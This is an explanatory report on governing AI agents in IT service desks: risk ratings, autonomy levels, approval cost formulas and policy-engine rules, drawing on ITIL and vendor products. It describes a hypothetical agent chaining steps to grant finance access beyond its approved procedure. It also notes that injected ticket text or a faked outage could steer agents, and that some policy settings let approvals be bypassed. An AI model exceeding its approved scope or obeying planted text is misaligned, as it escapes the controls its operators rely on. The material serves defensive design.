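# Policy controls and graduated autonomy for AI agents in IT service management

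## What IT service agents do and the change rules they work under

IT service management (ITSM) is the organised handling of IT requests, incidents and changes, usually through tickets in a shared system. When an employee forgets a password, a mail server stops responding or a new office needs a firewall port opened, someone records a ticket, someone works on it, and the ticket keeps a history of the work. Since about 2025, companies have begun to give part of this work to AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. Each tool call is a request to another system that names an operation and its arguments, such as "unlock" and the name of an account.

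Policy controls determine which tool calls an IT service agent may make alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never make. Under graduated autonomy, a company sets these limits separately for each kind of action and adjusts them as evidence comes in. IT departments have long governed their own staff in a similar way, and an agent on the service desk is subject to rules written for technicians and scripts.

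### Requests, incidents and changes

Most of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a framework of recommended practice that began in the British government in the 1980s. *Introductory Overview of ITIL 4* (Cartlidge, 2020), an official guide, calls it the most widely adopted ITSM guidance in the world. ITIL is only guidance, and companies adapt it, so two firms may use the same word for somewhat different procedures. Version 4 appeared in 2019, and PeopleCert, which now owns ITIL, announced version 5 in January 2026.

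The service desk logs each call or message as an incident or a service request, as AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) sets out. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service or a drop in its quality. A service request is for something new or different, such as a program, access to a folder or an account for a new hire. Impact and urgency together determine an incident's priority. First-line staff, or "Level 1", handle the simple cases and pass the rest to teams with more expertise.

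"Change" is a broader term than "incident" or "service request". ITIL 4, as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, defines a change as any addition, modification or removal that could directly or indirectly affect services. Installing a program to fulfill a request is therefore a change, and so is correcting a configuration to resolve an incident. Because one ticket can easily be both a request and a change, the rules for changes apply even to routine service desk work.

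Two kinds of record help the person who does the work. A runbook is a written procedure for a recurring task, with the steps in order, the checks between them and what to do when a step fails. The configuration management database (CMDB) records a company's IT components and how they depend on one another. *ITIL® glossary and abbreviations* (Hanna and Rance, 2011) gives name, location, version number and cost as examples of what it holds about a component. The dependencies matter more here because an engineer about to restart a database server uses them to check which services rely on it. If the entry is out of date, she may take down payroll without knowing it, and so may an agent that consults the same entry.

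### The three kinds of change

ITIL sorts changes by the approval they need. ITIL v5 Compass, an unofficial guide to the new version, lists the same three types as version 4: normal, emergency and standard.

A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. The person proposing it describes what will change, when, what could go wrong and how to restore the earlier state. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university policy based on ITIL, matches the depth of assessment to the risk and leaves the decision to a designated change authority. For high-impact changes, that authority may consult a change advisory board (CAB), which typically includes a change manager, technical experts and managers from the affected departments.

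The board's formal role is to advise, but in many companies a change must pass it to go ahead. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026), the documentation of a widely used ticketing platform, refers to "CAB authorization" as a step in the process. Researchers dispute whether such boards make changes any safer. ITIL 4 encourages companies to move approval closer to the work, and Metro State names peer review and automated testing as ways to do it. AWS's *What is ITIL?* also describes version 4 as open to automation and decentralised authority. A company can therefore let software approve some changes and still follow ITIL, although doing so may well depart from the company's usual practice.

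An emergency change, usually prompted by a major incident, goes through a shorter approval process because waiting would do more harm than a less thorough assessment. A few board members whom the company has named in advance decide whether to approve it.

A standard change is a low-risk, routine change that follows a set procedure and is approved in advance. ServiceNow's documentation says it must be frequent, with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. It then needs no approval from peers or the board. Metro State's *Change Management* adds that a defined trigger must start it. BMC, another ITSM software vendor, stresses full documentation, because a technician can go ahead without further authorisation when the procedure already covers what an approver would ask about. If someone alters the procedure, the risk must be assessed again.

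These change rules are already a form of graduated autonomy. To allow account unlocks, for example, the company wrote down the procedure, considered what could go wrong and approved it as a type of change. Since then, a first-line technician may have unlocked a hundred accounts a week without anyone approving each one individually. The same technician cannot touch a firewall rule without a normal change. Her autonomy is tied to the action rather than to her. She has it because the action has a record of going well, and the company can withdraw it.

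Approving a type of change can replace approving each case only if the cases are alike, and they are alike because the procedure determines what happens. There was little reason to spell out this condition in ITIL.

### How an agent differs from a script

Scripts meet that condition almost perfectly. An unlock script takes a user name, checks that the account is locked, clears the lock and writes a line in the ticket. Anyone who reads the script before it runs can list every call it could make. Only the user name varies, so approving the script comes close to approving all of its runs.

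An agent with the same job starts from the text of the ticket. Suppose an employee writes that she cannot get into the finance system and has a deadline at noon. The agent finds that her account is not locked. A script would stop there, but the agent may go on to check her group memberships, find that her colleagues belong to a group that she does not, and add her to it. Each step is a sensible move towards the goal in the ticket, but together they give her access to financial data under a procedure approved for unlocking accounts.

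The agent chose both the operation and its arguments at run time, based partly on what it read. A differently worded ticket, an old comment in the ticket's history or a stale CMDB entry could have changed either choice. An attacker can also plant text in these sources to steer the agent (prompt injection). Even an identical ticket may lead to different steps on another run. ServiceNow (2026) acknowledges this in the press release for its own agents, which describes AI models without workflows as probabilistic and liable to answer the same question differently.

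ServiceNow addresses this by pairing the model with fixed workflows. The model interprets the request and picks a workflow, and ordinary deterministic code carries it out. King and Mendis (2026), in *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, describe a similar mixture in the agent that their company built for its own IT team. The design removes much of the freedom in the finance example, since the model can no longer string together steps that nobody foresaw. But the model still selects the workflow and fills in the arguments, so it can still reset the wrong person's password. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, raised a related doubt in TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*, saying he wanted to see how well the controls prevent "improvisation" when the input is bad.

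A record of successful runs is also weaker evidence of future success for an agent than for a script. A script executes the same instructions each time, but a thousand clean runs of an agent show only that one version of a model handled those particular tickets well. The next ticket may be unlike them, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime.

Approving the procedure therefore no longer determines what will happen. A company can still decide in advance which individual tool calls the agent may make, by specifying the operation, its targets and the limits on its arguments. Those rules apply however the agent arrived at the call.

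### What companies have deployed

ServiceNow launched its Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist on 26 February 2026, as the first product in a line that it calls Autonomous Workforce. The release lists password resets, software access and network troubleshooting as its work. In the demonstration that TechTarget describes, a service desk manager added the agent to the team alongside human staff, and a card showed the tasks for which it was qualified:

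- password resets and account unlocks
- software installation
- network connectivity problems
- VPN access (the encrypted connection into the company's network)

SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) describes a demo video in which an AI agent diagnosed why an employee could not log in to the VPN. A ServiceNow spokesperson said customers set the thresholds at which the agent must hand a case to a person.

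At launch, only selected customers could use the agent, but a later ServiceNow release lists it as available. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the company had announced further specialists for IT operations, HR, finance, legal work, procurement and security.

The performance figures are ServiceNow's own. The company claims that its Autonomous Workforce handles over 90% of its employees' IT requests, and that the Level 1 agent resolves the cases assigned to it 99% faster than human staff do. These claims cover different sets of work, though TechTarget combined them as 90% of requests handled 99% faster. ServiceNow does not define "handling" or give a rate of wrong or reopened cases. Such terms can be used loosely. In the same release, the chief information officer of the city of Raleigh credits another ServiceNow product with "resolving" 98% of first contacts, but that product routes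 requests to the right destination.

Ivanti, a competitor, followed in April 2026 with a self-service agent for IT requests. Help Net Security's *Ivanti Neurons AI automates IT operations, reducing manual work and security risk* repeats Ivanti's description of an agent that resolves requests itself, with built-in guardrails for policy, approvals and data. Ivanti released the agent to a limited group, and it is off by default but available on request. The only customer in the announcement, Grand Bank, describes what it expects from the agent and has no results yet.

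King and Mendis were more cautious. Their agent builds and maintains parts of the ServiceNow platform, and a person reviews every write operation (anything that alters data or settings) before it runs. The agent connects under the identity of the user who gave it the task, so it can change only what that user could change. They report on a pilot of their own agent with a four-person team, and their headline saving of 80% in development costs is partly a forecast. They give more useful advice on where to begin, recommending a single workflow that is repetitive, rules-based, high in volume, easy to measure and easy to reverse. Most of these criteria could also be used to test whether a change qualifies as a standard change.

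### How far IT departments trust them

In October 2026 Riverbed, which sells network and application monitoring software, published a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the main results. Of the organisations, 90% want to use agents to support autonomous IT operations, but 77% hesitate to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. Only 41% consider their environment fully prepared. On average, respondents estimated that 19% of their IT operations run automatically today, and 21% of respondents expect full autonomy within a year.

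The first two figures are probably consistent, although they look contradictory. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* explains that most respondents want AI to propose workflows while people oversee the key decisions, so "autonomous" here often means autonomous up to the approval step. The headline on Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) says 77% "require" human approval, which is a stronger claim than "hesitate" because a firm can hesitate and still go ahead.

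ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that 42% of all respondents are confident in their organisation's AI governance. Confidence is lowest among technical specialists, the people closest to the systems, at 36%. Only 17% of the specialists expect fully autonomous agents to make up a large part of how their employer operates in the next few years.

Other surveys suggest that companies are less cautious in practice. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, and in each of five categories of AI more than half said that their systems either work within set rules with nobody routinely checking them or complete a process without a person's sign-off. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) cautions that the managers were describing what they believe their own teams run. The categories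 also include chatbots and predictive analytics, which may never make changes to a server. Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment, reports that 24% of 1,396 respondents endorse full autonomy with no human oversight.

Ivanti (2026) surveyed 1,500 IT professionals about their AI tools and rules. 46% already use AI to automate patch deployment, and 85% have AI policies or oversight mechanisms, but only 24% say that people follow the policies very consistently in daily work. Riverbed, Cisco and Ivanti all sell products that address the concerns they measured, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between Ivanti's last two figures is more informative, since it shows that far more organizations have AI policies than follow them very consistently.

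### The running example

The rest of the discussion uses an invented company, with made-up figures, that has 5,000 employees and an IT department that has introduced an agent. The agent handles 2,230 actions of six kinds each month. The right-hand column shows how the firm's technicians treated the same work before they had the agent.

| Action | Per month | Share of total | Earlier treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
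| Account unlocks and password resets | 1,200 | 53.8% | Standard change |
| Software installations | 600 | 26.9% | Standard change, from a list of permitted programs |
| Access grants | 300 | 13.5% | Service request, with the system owner's approval |
| Production service restarts | 80 | 3.6% | Runbook step during an incident |
| Firewall changes | 40 | 1.8% | Normal change |
| Storage deletions | 10 | 0.4% | Normal change |

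"Production" means the live systems the business runs on, as opposed to test copies. At 21 working days a month, the total is about 106 actions a day.

The uneven volumes affect how to read a vendor's headline figure. An agent confined to the first three rows would do 94% of this firm's work by count without ever restarting a service, opening a firewall or deleting a disk. The other 130 actions a month include the ones that can cut off every employee at once or permanently destroy data.

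## Sorting actions by risk and giving each an autonomy level

The six kinds of work in the invented company's table are too broad for each to have a single limit. "Production service restart", for example, covers both the canteen menu site and the order system. The company first needs an inventory that lists each operation with its target, so that these restarts are separate entries, as are resetting a clerk's password and resetting an administrator's.

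### Building the inventory

Some lines in the inventory also need a range of arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a platform that runs copies of programs across a group of machines. An agent may have a tool that sets the number of copies. Raising the number from three to four is routine, but setting it to zero switches the program off. An inventory that listed only tool names would give both calls the same rating.

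Most of the actions that need a rating appear in old tickets. The rest can be found by checking what the agent's credentials allow, because an account created to unlock users may also have the right to delete them. If the agent could call an operation that nobody has rated, it is safer to block that operation until someone rates it.

The company then rates each line on five points, starting with reversibility. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a training page for engineers who use its Azure cloud, treats an action as reversible if a person can undo it completely and without permanent consequences. Creating a work item passes that test, but deleting a stored password or key does not. Access grants are harder to classify, because an administrator can remove an employee from the payroll group, but she will still know any salaries she read there.

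Blast radius is the set of users, systems and data that a wrong action could harm, from one person for an account unlock to perhaps all 5,000 people for a firewall change. Privilege covers the permissions the action uses or grants. Data exposed is whatever the action lets someone read. The fifth factor, the time until someone notices an error, depends largely on whom the error harms. An employee who is still locked out calls back within minutes, but one who is given a confidential folder by mistake has no reason to complain, so the error may go unnoticed until the next access review.

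Microsoft combines two of these points into a ceiling on autonomy:

| | Small blast radius | Medium blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Agent may act alone | Agent needs approval | No ceiling given |
| Hard to reverse | Agent needs approval | Agent proposes, a person acts | Agent proposes, a person acts |

The empty case covers actions that are easy to reverse but affect many people, such as restarting the mail server during working hours. These actions need at least approval, since a medium blast radius already requires it. The same page lists operations that a person must always authorise, however well the agent's instructions have performed in tests. They include production deployments, access to stored secrets, role assignments and changes to network security rules.

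A company that scores risk with numbers instead of a lookup table should use an action's highest score, not its average. Suppose it scores each factor from 1 (harmless) to 3 (severe), and a storage deletion gets 3 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 1 for each of the other three. The average is 1.6, which looks mild for an action that can permanently destroy data, while the highest score is 3.

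### When approval is worth its cost

Ratings identify the dangerous actions, but a human check also has a price, and for some actions the price is higher than the benefit. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong and L the loss if it is. With no review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of the wrong actions reduces it to p × L × (1 − d), but every review costs c in the reviewer's time and w in delay. Approval is the cheaper choice when

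c + w + p × L × (1 − d) < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c + w.

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, and the right side is what review costs. With invented figures, four cases come out as follows:

| Action | p | L | d | p × L × d | c | w | c + w | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account unlock | 0.5% | $200 | 80% | $0.80 | $4 | $5 | $9 | Act alone |
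| Firewall change | 3% | $50,000 | 60% | $900 | $60 | $40 | $100 | Approval |
| Restart on a quiet afternoon | 10% | $3,000 | 50% | $150 | $10 | $0 | $10 | Approval |
| Restart during a live outage | 10% | $3,000 | 50% | $150 | $10 | $4,500 | $4,510 | Act alone |

For the unlock, c is four minutes of a technician's time at $60 an hour, and w is ten minutes of an idle employee's time at $30 an hour. The result doesn't depend much on these estimates, since the agent would have to get 5.6% of unlocks wrong for approval to pay for itself. The firewall result, which favors approval, is just as robust, since a reviewer who caught only 7% of the errors would still be worth the cost.

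The two restarts are the same operation on the same service, but one happens during an outage, when customers are already cut off. A wrong restart causes six minutes of downtime at $500 a minute. Finding an approver during the outage takes ten minutes. The restart would end the outage nine times in ten, so the delay costs an average of 0.9 × 10 × $500 = $4,500, thirty times as much as the errors that approval would prevent.

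That conclusion has two limits. If a restart could corrupt a database, L may be far above $3,000, and once it passes $90,200, approval is cheaper even during an outage. The chance of error also changes during an incident. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a failing downstream database, and makes the incident worse with each attempt. After two failed restarts, the chance that a third is wrong may be 90%. Review would then prevent $1,350 of loss, while the delay would cost only $500 because the restart would probably not have helped. The company can therefore let the agent restart the service twice and require a person's approval for the third attempt.

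The formula compares approval with no approval, but leaves out the option of not letting the agent perform the action. For a storage deletion with p = 2%, L = $500,000 and d = 70%, approval is clearly better than no approval, but the errors the reviewer misses still cost an average of $3,000 per deletion. If a technician working by hand makes the same mistake 0.2% of the time, her errors cost an average of $1,000. Giving the job to the agent would save perhaps half an hour of her time but add $2,000 in expected loss. The company should let the agent prepare the request and have the technician delete the disk, unless the storage system keeps deleted disks long enough to restore them.

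All of these inputs are hard to know. A new agent has no error record to estimate p from, and d tends to fall as reviewers tire. Rough guesses are good enough when the two sides of the inequality differ by a factor of a hundred, but if they are close, it is safer to start by requiring approval and measuring the inputs.

### Password resets and the Clorox case

A lawsuit over password resets gives a reason to separate them from account unlocks. The running example puts the two in the same row, and ServiceNow's list of tasks for its Level 1 agent also groups them. Both are quick, frequent and confined to one account, and service desks commonly call both "low risk".

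In July 2025 the American cleaning products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT services company that staffed its service desk, over a cyberattack on 11 August 2023. According to TechInformed's account of the complaint, a criminal phoned the desk several times, posed as an employee and asked for new passwords. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in which the staff allegedly comply without even asking for an employee number. One of the resets was for a member of Clorox's IT security team and gave the attacker wider access. The Record quotes Clorox's claim that the attack paralysed its corporate network. Clorox is seeking $380 million, including $49 million in direct damages.

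Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says it had for resets. The help desk was supposed to send callers to MyID, a verification and self-reset tool. If MyID was down, staff had to ask for the manager's name and the caller's MyID user name before resetting anything, then send confirmation emails. The complaint alleges that staff skipped these steps. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and that it performed them reasonably.

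The allegations in the case remain unproven. In March 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. A judge at that stage assumes that the complaint's facts are true, so the ruling does not settle what happened on the calls. It is still relevant to the risk label for handling credentials, because the court refused to treat this as a low-level administrative task and regarded it as a critical security function, according to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm's commentary.

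Attackers use this route against other companies too. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, from the login software company Okta, describes callers who impersonate employees, obtain a reset and then register their own device for multi-factor authentication (MFA), the second proof of identity that a login requires. Together, the reset and the registered device let them keep using the account.

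Unlocking an account mainly helps someone who already knows the password, though it also gives someone guessing a few more tries. Resetting a password gives a working password to whoever asked. A reset can therefore work as designed and still give the wrong person access, and none of the five ratings captures that risk unless the assessor considers who might be making the request.

A reviewer who sees the same ticket as the agent has no better idea who wrote it, so d is close to zero and, under the approval rule, approval is nearly worthless however large the loss. An identity check lowers p instead. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an impostor and a successful impersonation costs $49 million, the direct damages that Clorox claims. The expected loss is then $490 per reset, and a check that stops nine impostors in ten saves $441 of it. Few service desk tasks have a control with such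 a high return. A separate system has to perform the check for the agent, because a language model, like a hurried technician, may accept a persuasive story.

### Stale records and chains of harmless steps

A stale CMDB entry misleads a scoring program as easily as it misleads an engineer. Suppose a server's entry shows a test website and no dependants, although a team moved part of payroll there six months ago. The program rates a restart as low risk, and the agent restarts the server on payday. The agent has no information beyond the entry, whereas a technician might have remembered the move.

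In their survey of agents in network and IT operations, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) sort such records by how far an agent should trust them. They count CMDB entries with a named owner as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat logs and outside text as untrusted. They treat freshness separately, since even an authoritative record can go out of date, and propose that each record carry its date, version and origin. The company can use the date in its ratings. For example, if nobody has confirmed a server's entry for 90 days, the server could get the highest blast-radius rating until someone does. The company can also check live network connections just before a restart, which would have revealed the payroll traffic.

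Chains of actions are a harder problem because a sequence can do harm even when each call has an accurate risk score. Resetting a password and registering a new phone for MFA are both ordinary service desk tasks. If both are done on the same account in one afternoon, whoever has the new password and phone controls the account, as in the campaign that Okta describes. The earlier finance example followed the same pattern.

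A security team can rate the few combinations of actions it already knows about, but rating every combination in advance does not scale, since eight actions give 64 ordered pairs and 512 sequences of three. Keeping a running total of risk requires less foresight. For example, once the agent has changed an account's password, any further change to that account on the same day could require a person's involvement, regardless of that change's own risk score.

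Podala Narasimha suggests judging the whole session by three properties, an idea he takes from the programmer Simon Willison and from Meta. He asks whether the agent reads text that an outsider could have written, whether it can reach confidential data or use special privileges, and whether it can send information out or alter a system. Serious harm typically requires all three. A service desk agent usually receives untrusted input, because anyone can write a ticket. If it also reads confidential files, it should not be able to send email without a person's approval.

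### Ladders of autonomy

Once the company has its risk ratings, it needs a set of autonomy levels to assign. The usual starting point is a model from research on aircraft and control rooms. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which system functions designers should automate, and how far. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each function can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic.

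A service desk agent may gather logs and diagnose a fault without help but have no authority to repair it. A single "level of automation" for the agent would hide that difference. The main criteria for judging a design in the four-function model are its effects on people, including their workload, their grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Later researchers doubt how well such models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators and automation, agree with an earlier critic that the models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The four functions are still useful for dividing the work, but they do not show how well a reviewer will perform.

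Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published a simpler ladder in May 2026, which IT-Online reproduces. Its four levels are close to the ones that the invented company will use:

- Observe: the agent reads defined data sources, and only the person who asked sees the output.
- Advise: it drafts or recommends, and people review the output and carry out any action themselves.
- Act with approval: it can write data, send messages or alter configurations, but only after a person approves each action.
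- Act autonomously: it acts within set limits, while people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

Each autonomy level adds controls to those of the level below. An agent that only observes needs scoped access, logging and basic tests. One that advises also needs accuracy checks, because people tend to trust a confidently worded draft. At the highest level, Gartner expects continuous monitoring, fast rollback, a named owner and circuit breakers (rules that stop the agent automatically). Gartner also separates an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access, so an agent that only observes may still be dangerous if it can read every salary in the firm. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discovered only after incidents. However, Gartner sells advice on governance, and IT-Online gives no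 method for the forecast.

Gartner defines an autonomy level by what people do, and a company can easily claim that its people do it. Bilal and colleagues define a level by three things that someone can check by inspecting the system: the tools the agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it cannot bypass. A gate allows or denies a proposed action based on the evidence the agent has collected, the company's policy, and its invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as "the guest network never reaches payroll"). If the agent can bypass a gate, for example through a general command line, its actual level is higher than the documented one.

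They define four levels of increasing autonomy. A read-only copilot searches and summarises. An analyst also runs diagnostic queries and proposes causes, and must support its conclusions with tool output. A planner-executor drafts changes and applies them through a few approved tools. A closed-loop controller continuously monitors, acts and verifies within a narrow range of actions.

For each rung they also write an "assurance contract" with five parts: the permitted tools, the evidence that the agent must collect, the gates, the duties of rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets. For restarts during an outage, the invented company might fill it in like this:

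| Part of the contract | Restart during a declared outage |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read monitoring data and the CMDB; restart services on a list of 12 |
| Required evidence | An error rate from the last five minutes; a CMDB entry confirmed within 90 days |
| Gates | The service is on the list; the incident manager has declared an outage |
| Rollout, rollback and audit | Confirm recovery within two minutes, or page the on-call engineer; write every step to the ticket |
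| Budgets | Two restarts per service per incident |

The form is useful because an empty cell shows a missing control. But it is still a proposal, and Bilal and colleagues say that nobody has validated all of its parts at every autonomy level. A gate also protects only against what its designers modelled, so it will approve a restart based on a false CMDB entry.

Their evidence also supports caution about the highest autonomy level. Among 185 sources, they found 13 working systems that had been evaluated: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none had an independently assessed rollback. They conclude that evidence is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but becomes scarcer as agents gain the power to change things. Companies may run better systems than the literature records, as the authors acknowledge,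 but buyers cannot rely on unpublished evidence.

### Per agent, per action, per trigger or per environment

A company must also decide what each autonomy level applies to. Setting one level for the whole agent is simplest, but in the running example any single level is too strict for some actions or too loose for others. If every action needs approval, reviewers face about 106 requests a working day, most of them for account unlocks and software installations. If no action needs approval, the agent can delete storage without review. IT-Online quotes Gartner analyst Shiva Varma on the same mistake at company scale, where uniform rules restrict simple agents too much and powerful agents too little.

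Setting the autonomy level per action fixes most of this and matches the way change management already works. But it treats a restart on a quiet afternoon the same as one during an outage. To distinguish them, the level must also depend on the trigger, the event that set the agent to work. If an outage loosens the limits, an attacker gains by faking one, and a ticket that reads "URGENT: total outage" is easy to write. The outage declaration must therefore come from the incident manager or the monitoring system, never from text the agent has read.

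The environment is the fourth possibility. Podala Narasimha combines it with the kind of tool:

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews and merges the draft |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Automatic, with notice | Approval |
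| Destroy (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Staging is a test copy of the live system. The scheme lets an agent practise there, where mistakes do little harm, and offers a drafting tool as an alternative to every tool that acts, so that much of the work can be reviewed before it reaches production. He reports no measurements of how it performs. It is also less useful for a service desk than for a software team, since requests such as password resets have to be handled in the live system. Nearly everything the invented company's agent does is production work, so requiring approval for every action in production would bring back the 106 requests a day and delay the restart in the outage by ten minutes.

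The most workable arrangement is to set a base autonomy level from the action and its target, then adjust it for the environment and the trigger. If two settings conflict, the stricter one should apply. Any exception that loosens a limit, such as the one for outages, should be listed separately in the inventory with its own rating and owner.

### How two products set the levels

Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells for diagnosing and repairing faults in its cloud, sets the autonomy level for each trigger. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes an action such as restarting a slow application, and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did. In either mode, the agent also needs permission to act on the resource, which is set separately. Microsoft says that if the agent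 lacks this permission, it asks for temporary access on behalf of a user, even in Autonomous mode.

In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for Azure infrastructure operations, such as commands to the cloud's management tools and to Kubernetes. The agent can send an email, post in a chat channel or query an outside data source without approval in either mode, although sending email is among the actions that most need a gate under the three-property test above. A company that wants a person to check those actions first must add a Tool Access Policy or a hook. A Tool Access Policy sets allow, ask or deny for an individual tool and overrides the run mode. A hook is code that runs before or after a tool call.

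A new agent starts in Review, but that setting applies only to triggers without their own mode. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. An administrator who has seen "Review" on the agent's settings page can therefore create a response plan for production, leave the mode unchanged, and have an agent that repairs live systems without asking. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and, on its training page, requires human approval for changes to production, so the default for response plans contradicts its own advice. Anyone who takes over an existing installation should check every plan and task separately, because changing the agent's general setting will not change a task that has its own.

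ServiceNow offers supervised and autonomous execution, which its *Building AI Agents Guide* for developers calls "copilot" and "autopilot". A single agent has a separate setting for each tool, while a workflow of several agents has one setting for the whole workflow, with "copilot" as the default. In the guide's sample agent, the tool that looks up incidents runs on "autopilot", which is sensible because it only reads data. The sample also instructs the model never to modify anything without the user's approval. The model may not follow that instruction, but the sample agent is safe because neither of its tools can modify a record.

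Setting autonomy for each tool nearly gives each action its own level, but it does not distinguish between targets. If one tool resets all passwords, "autopilot" applies to both a clerk's password and an administrator's. To treat them differently, the company can give the agent two tools with different permitted targets or put the distinction into a policy rule. Workflow settings are even coarser, because one mode applies to everything in the workflow.

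ServiceNow's ready-made ITSM agents have more cautious defaults than Azure's response plans. Their configuration records are read-only on delivery, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* (2025). To have the agents start automatically, a customer must copy the workflow and activate the copy, every agent in it and a trigger. An administrator is unlikely to do all that by accident, but may do it without rating the risk of the actions, since none of these steps requires a rating.

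### The levels for the invented company

The company splits its six rows into nine. Resets for ordinary staff run without approval once a separate system has confirmed the requester's identity, because an approver would add little. Technicians still handle resets for administrators' accounts and phone the person back on a known number. The system owner still approves access grants, as before the agent was introduced. A reviewer checks firewall changes even though an engineer can reverse them, because a rule that opens a port may go unnoticed for months, whereas one that blocks traffic causes complaints within minutes.

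With these levels, the agent acts alone on 1,810 of the 2,230 monthly actions (81%). An approver reviews 390, or about 19 per working day instead of 106. Technicians carry out the remaining 30 with the agent's advice.

| Action and target | Per month | Reversibility | Blast radius | Privilege | Data exposed | Time until an error is noticed | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, ordinary account | 800 | High | One user | Low | That user's | Minutes | Act alone |
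| Password reset, ordinary account | 380 | Low if the requester is an impostor | One user at first | Medium | That user's | Hours or days | Act alone, after an identity check |
| Unlock or reset, administrator or security account | 20 | Low | Whole company | High | Potentially all | Hours or days | Advise; a technician acts |
| Software installation from the permitted list | 600 | High | One computer | Low | None | Days | Act alone |
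| Access grant | 300 | Low once someone has read the data | One system | Medium | That system's | Months | Act with approval |
| Restart of a listed service in a declared outage | 30 | High | The service's users | Medium | None | Minutes | Act alone, at most twice per incident |
| Any other production restart | 50 | Medium | The service and its dependants | Medium | None | Minutes | Act with approval |
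| Firewall change | 40 | Medium | Up to 5,000 users | High | Systems behind the firewall | Minutes or months | Act with approval |
| Storage deletion | 10 | Low | The data's users | High | None | Days or weeks | Advise; a technician acts |

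## Writing and testing the policy rules

To enforce the autonomy levels it has chosen in the table, the company turns each line into policy rules that a program can check. This program, the policy engine, runs outside the language model. It receives each tool call as structured data and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", which sends the call to a person for approval. Similarly, in GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an administrator sets each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny".

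### What a rule contains

A rule can set conditions on who makes the call, the operation, its target, its arguments and the context. Suppose the agent is about to reset the password of Maria Lopez, a clerk:

| Part of the call | In this case | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The service desk agent, acting for Maria Lopez | Login system |
| Operation | Reset a password | The agent |
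| Target | The account "mlopez", an ordinary account | The agent names the account; the staff directory gives its type |
| Arguments | The new password expires after one hour | The agent |
| Context | Production; no open incident; identity check passed four minutes ago | Monitoring, ticket and identity systems |

The agent chooses the operation, the target and the arguments, so an instruction planted in a ticket can change all three. Every other input to a policy rule, such as an outage declaration, has to come from systems the agent cannot write to.

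AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same division in a retail example. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model fills in the order quantity. A rule can cap that quantity but cannot check whether the customer asked for it.

### When rules conflict or none applies

Under default deny, the engine blocks any call that no rule allows. This follows the earlier advice to block an operation until someone has rated it. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, an engine with no rules denies everything.

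Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains that in Azure SRE Agent, a call that matches no rule falls back on the product's other settings and runs if neither the tool nor its connector requires approval. A forgotten rule may therefore let through an action that nobody considered, whereas in AWS's engine it blocks a legitimate request and somebody complains.

Rules can also contradict each other. In Cedar, AWS's policy language, a denial always overrides a permission, whatever order the rules are in. Azure checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask, so "allow" overrides "ask". Any user can therefore skip an approval that an administrator wanted by adding an allow rule for a single conversation. Microsoft intends this for cases such as an on-call engineer who needs a temporary override.

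An ask rule in Azure pauses the agent only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode the product approves the call automatically, so an ask rule for production restarts does not stop them in an incident response plan left at its Autonomous default. A hook that returns "ask" pauses the agent in both modes. However, a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny rule, so anyone reviewing an installation needs to read the hooks before the rules.

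### A rule set for the invented company

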